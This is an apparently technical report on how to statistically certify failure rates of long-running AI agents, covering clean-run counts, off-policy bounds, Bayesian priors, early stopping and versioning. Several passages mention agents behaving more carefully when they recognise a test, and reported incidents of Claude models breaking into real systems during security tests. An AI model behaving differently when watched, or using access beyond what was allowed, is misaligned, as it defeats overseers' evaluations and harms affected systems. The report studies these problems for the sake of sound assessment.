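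This growth is polynomial. If ε shrinks as one over the square root of the number of logs, doubling the task's length requires about four times as many logs to keep the error in a success rate constant. Keeping the error constant in a sum of rewards from every step requires 16 times as many, which agrees with the H⁴ growth that Zhang and Jiang found for fitted models.

But ε has to be small in the situations that the new agent reaches, and the evaluator can measure it only in the situations in the old agent's logs. Suppose the simulator is always wrong after the agent opens the debugger and perfect otherwise. If the old agent opened the debugger at one step in 10,000, the simulator's error on held-out logs is 0.0001 per step, which suggests a bias below 1 point over 80 steps. If the new agent opens it at one step in 100, 55% of its simulated 80-step runs go wrong.

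Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to rank agents and spending a small number of real runs on those that rank highest or are hardest to separate. Real runs can also correct the simulator's values. The evaluator simulates the new agent on a large set of tasks, does real runs on 100 of them, and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results on those 100 to the simulated average. This removes the bias, however wrong the simulator is. If the simulated results have a correlation of 0.8 with the real ones and the evaluator scales them to fit, the variance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of what the 100 real runs alone would give. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error drops from 0.049 to 0.029, equivalent to 278 real runs. If the correlation is zero, the standard error stays at 0.049.

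## What a certificate for a long-running agent can claim

A company that wants to leave its coding agent unattended for a week needs an upper limit on how often the agent fails, not just an estimate of how often it succeeds. In this report, a certificate is such a limit with a stated confidence level. It applies to one version of the agent, one distribution of tasks and one length of run. For example, an evaluator might certify with 95% confidence that a given version damages customer data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 week-long maintenance runs. The certificate doesn't cover the agent after a change to its model, system prompt, tools or permissions.

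### Counting clean runs

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator finds the largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. A hundred clean runs therefore support an upper limit of about 3% on the probability that a run fails.

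To certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or 2,995 runs without a failure. If each run takes a week, that is about 57 years of agent time. The 95% confidence means that an agent whose failure rate was above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the limit holds.

To have a good chance of passing, an agent must fail much less often than the limit allows. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than once in about 58,000 runs on average. If the evaluator decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the test needs about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995.

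Software is easy to copy, so 2,995 copies could finish the test in a single week. But they would all run under the same conditions. If a server certificate expires one week in fifty and ruins every run that week, the test has a 98% chance of missing this failure.

The number of different tasks also matters. In METR's data, an agent usually solved a given task either every time or never. If dangerous failures follow the same pattern, repeating a task provides no new evidence, and 228 tasks like METR's cannot support a limit below 1.3%, no matter how many times the agent completes each one without a failure.

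An evaluator who misses a failure counts that run as clean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If a search catches only 80% of failures, the evaluator needs 3,744 apparently clean runs instead of 2,995, and the 80% is itself an estimate.

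### Replacing long runs with short ones

A week has 168 hours, so 2,995 week-long runs total 503,160 hours. If the agent fails at a constant rate per hour, 503,160 one-hour runs provide the same evidence. The shorter runs are also easier to schedule and check.

Suppose, though, that the agent's log files fill its disk after 90 hours, so every week-long run fails. The one-hour runs would all still succeed, and the evaluator would certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 because the data didn't cover hours 2 to 168.

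Smaller departures from a constant rate also matter. Suppose that the accumulated risk of failure grows as t^k, as it does on the Weibull curve. The clean one-hour runs limit the risk in the first hour to about 6 in a million. Multiplying by 168^k gives the limit for a week:

| Exponent k | Failure rate during the run | Limit for a week-long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.013% |
| 1 | Constant | 0.10% |
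| 1.5 | Rises | 1.3% |
| 2 | Rises | 15% |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in the assumed exponent, which changes the limit by a factor of about 1,200. Published estimates of this exponent for agents fall on both sides of 1.

Several things could make an agent's rate change over the week. The transcript grows, and a scaffold may start replacing old parts of it with summaries, which never happens in a one-hour run. Errors in the record can make later errors more likely. The agent also leaves behind things such as temporary files, half-finished database changes and running programs, which starting a fresh run every hour would clear away. Meanwhile, passwords expire, websites change and users ask for different things.

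The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes. If an agent is more careful in tests than in real work, extra test runs of any length will make the certificate more precise but won't correct for that difference.

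In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli explain that if the failure rate isn't constant, the tester has to put the system into a random state from every point in the mission that matters and test it there. An evaluator could do this for an agent by saving its state on each day of some real week-long runs and starting short tests from the saved states. But a thousand short tests from the same saved state share whatever is unusual about it, so the evaluator still needs many long runs.

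### Bounds from another agent's logs

Old logs could in principle replace some of these runs. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses importance-weighted returns from the logs to compute a lower bound on the new agent's value. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares several ways to compute this bound.

The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent numbers between 0 and b, the true mean is at least the observed mean minus

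b · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For fresh runs scored between 0 and 1, b is 1, and 150 runs give a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence. For weighted logs, b is the largest possible weight. In the 60/40 example with 100 decisions, that is 1.2^100, or about 83 million. The number of runs grows with b², so the same margin takes about 10^18 logged runs.

The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance, and the range b appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. This reduces the requirement to about 7 billion logs. The range term accounts for almost all of them, since the weights' actual variance is only about 50.

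Thomas and colleagues removed b by clipping the weighted returns at a limit c. Clipping biases an estimate downwards, but a lower bound remains valid because a number that is probably below the clipped mean is probably also below the true mean. A small c lowers the mean too much and a large c brings back the range problem, so they use a twentieth of the logs to choose c and compute the bound from the rest.

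They tested the bounds on a simplified version of Mountain Car with 20 steps and 100,000 logged runs. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest in the logs was 316. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a value that cannot be below 0, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed return instead of the largest possible return, gave 0.055. The clipped bound was 0.154.

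In the 60/40 example, suppose the new agent always succeeds. With 100 decisions, Thomas and colleagues' bound needs about 65,000 logs to show that the agent's success rate is at least 0.9. That is far fewer than 7 billion, but 29 fresh runs without a failure would show the same. With 500 decisions, the bound needs billions of logs.

Logs compare even worse with fresh runs when failures are rare. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires a lower bound of 0.999 on the success rate, and clipping can remove almost none of the mean without missing that bound. At 100 decisions, this takes about 500 million logs, compared with 2,995 fresh runs. The evaluator also has to subtract the lower bound on the success rate from 1, because clipping the weighted failures directly would make the failure rate look too low.

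The bound stays valid even if the old agent never took some of the new agent's actions. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the missing runs can only add to the true mean, and leaving them out lowers the bound. The bound still depends on correct action probabilities.

Weighting states can reduce the number of logged runs needed much further. In the 60/40 example, Yin and Wang's estimator had a variance of 0.26 per logged run. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, gives a margin of 0.1 with about 520 logged runs. But this calculation uses a large-sample variance and requires complete states to recur across runs, so it doesn't help with an agent that acts on its whole transcript.

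Bootstrapping is another alternative. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that guaranteed bounds can need too much data for fields such as robotics, while bootstrap bounds need less but are only approximate. The approximation is a serious drawback for a certificate, because resampling cannot add failures that are missing from the logs.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers had the same problem long before language models existed. For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is a failure probability of 10^(−9) over a 10-hour flight, which means an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated that observing one failure would take 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

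They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from how reliability improves as they fix bugs. In one of six programs, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to show up. For the other five programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

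A limit of 1 in 1,000 per week is much less demanding. It is about 6 × 10^(−6) failures per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability, so their pessimism about ultra-reliable software doesn't rule out such a certificate.

Some systems can also run faster in a test than in use. An agent that watches a server and makes one decision an hour makes 168 decisions in a week. If each decision takes 30 seconds and the evaluator can skip the time between decisions, a simulated week takes 84 minutes, and a single copy of the agent completes 2,995 weeks in about 175 days. Butler and Finelli caution that slow systems usually need more computing time per input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An agent that writes code all week has little idle time to skip and produces a lot of output to check.

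*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

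Zero deaths is also the best possible result. Estimating the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for that fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would demonstrate it only half the time. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock considered a few million miles enough to say something useful about them. An agent evaluator might similarly certify a limit on common minor failures and rely on other kinds of evidence for rare disasters.

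### What the evaluator knew before the test

These calculations start from complete ignorance about the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what that implies in Bayesian terms. After a time t_0 without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the system a probability of

t_0/(t_0 + t)

of running for a further time t without one. An agent that has worked for one clean week therefore has an even chance of another. For a 99.9% chance, it would need 999 clean weeks.

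Prior knowledge can reduce how much testing is needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020), Zhao, Robu and colleagues replied to Kalra and Paddock that developers have reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many prior distributions fit that belief, so the method uses the one that leaves the evaluator least confident in the car's safety after the test.

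Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to certify with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in the agent's favour therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each run without a failure multiplies the odds by 0.99999/0.999, or about 1.00099, so 755 such runs are enough. An evaluator who starts with only 10% confidence needs 5,191 runs, which is more than the 2,995 needed without a prior.

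Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for cars. The figure fell from 275 million miles to 69 million with a strong prior and rose to 476 million with a weak one.

The evaluator then has to justify the 90%. In a car, a simple system that stops it safely can provide much of the confidence, because engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a restriction outside the model, such as a database account without permission to delete anything. If the restriction works, it prevents deletions however the agent behaves on its fifth day. But in all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An evaluator who relied on that isolation would have started with far too much confidence.

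A developer's record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If n earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good versions, that probability is 90%, but only if the ninth is similar enough to belong in the same series. They point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A newly trained model is probably harder to compare with its predecessor than a revised program is.

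Adding a second agent to check the first also helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Suppose each agent misses an error on 1% of tasks. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it on 0.01%. But if each misses errors only on the hardest tenth of tasks, and on 10% of those independently of the other, both miss it on 0.1% of all tasks, ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, where inputs that were difficult for one program were often difficult for the others.

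*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, defends doing the simple calculation even when its assumptions are unrealistic, because evidence that is inadequate under ideal conditions, with nothing changing during the test, is certainly inadequate in practice.

### What developers and regulators do now

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but not 99% ones. It says measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks. These tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human completion times harder to measure reliably. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method would change a 99% horizon much more than a 50% one. Showing a success rate of at least 99% on tasks of one length would take 299 different tasks without a failure, but METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, with lengths from seconds to 30 hours.

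Anthropic's risk reports state their overall result in words rather than as a failure rate. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had by August raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

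The August report bases its rating on a chain of claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. The report supports this with experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce such models, the way the company trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. This is much closer to Littlewood and Strigini's combination of different kinds of evidence than to counting clean runs. The arguments also overlap, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the current tests and the experience with earlier models.

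Such an argument is difficult for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but they say it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

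Safety standards for conventional software discuss statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest of its four levels but states that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. For a system in continuous use, that level requires fewer than 10^(−8) dangerous failures per hour, and showing this would take 300 million hours without one.

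AI rules are less specific about numbers. As Li and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments before high-risk systems go on the market, and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers monitoring after deployment. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a maximum failure rate for agents. It also defines high risk mainly by what a system is for, so the same agent may need an assessment in one job and not in another.

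### Looking at the results early

Evaluators running a test for months are tempted to look at the results before it ends. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if they look once, at a time fixed in advance. If they check at ten evenly spaced times and stop as soon as the interval excludes a given value, the chance of excluding that value when it is the true one rises from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%.

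Anytime-valid methods avoid this problem. To test whether the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and picks a plausible lower rate, such as 1 in 10,000. After each clean run, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, which is slightly more than 1. After each failure, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the score doesn't rise on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and issue the certificate as soon as the score reaches 20.

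This takes 3,327 clean runs if there are no failures, compared with 2,995 in the fixed test. A failure adds 2,557 clean runs to the total but doesn't end the test. (Choosing a plausible rate of zero gives back the original 2,995, and the first failure then reduces the score to zero for good.)

Restarting the test is different from looking early. Suppose a developer tests a version, finds a failure, makes a fix that doesn't help and begins again from zero. If every version has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs, each has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, there is a 51% chance that at least one has passed. Anyone who sees only the final clean test would take it for ordinary evidence at 95% confidence, so a certificate should list the earlier attempts.

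### Certifying the next version

With 100 copies running at once, 2,995 week-long runs take 30 weeks. Developers often release new versions within weeks of each other, so they could easily replace the version being certified before the test ends.

Evidence gathered before a repair may not apply afterward, even if the repair succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it could do. They see no way to regain confidence except running the changed software for a long time without a failure. Even when every fix works, reliability improves more slowly over time because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system they examined, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose by a factor of 12.

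If a developer updates an agent 20 times and certifies each version at 95% confidence, there may be a 64% chance of wrongly certifying at least one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes an algorithm that applies a guarantee to a series of updates. The user sets the minimum performance and the acceptable chance of getting a policy that falls below it. To keep the total chance of error across 20 updates within 5%, the developer can allow each one 0.25%. Covering all 20 updates this way only doubles the number of clean runs needed per version, from 2,995 to 5,989.

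Conservative Bayesian inference can use some of the evidence from before an update. If the developer is 90% confident that the update has kept the failure rate at or below 1 in 100,000, 755 runs without a failure are again enough. That confidence is easier to defend when the update changes one tool and keeps the same model and permissions than when it introduces a newly trained model.

Customers' own runs also add up quickly. If 3,000 customers each use the same version for a week, their runs total as much time as the 57-year test. Telephone companies learned how reliable their switches were in a similar way, by operating very many copies. But the customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and 3,000 of them have relied on the agent before the certificate is issued.
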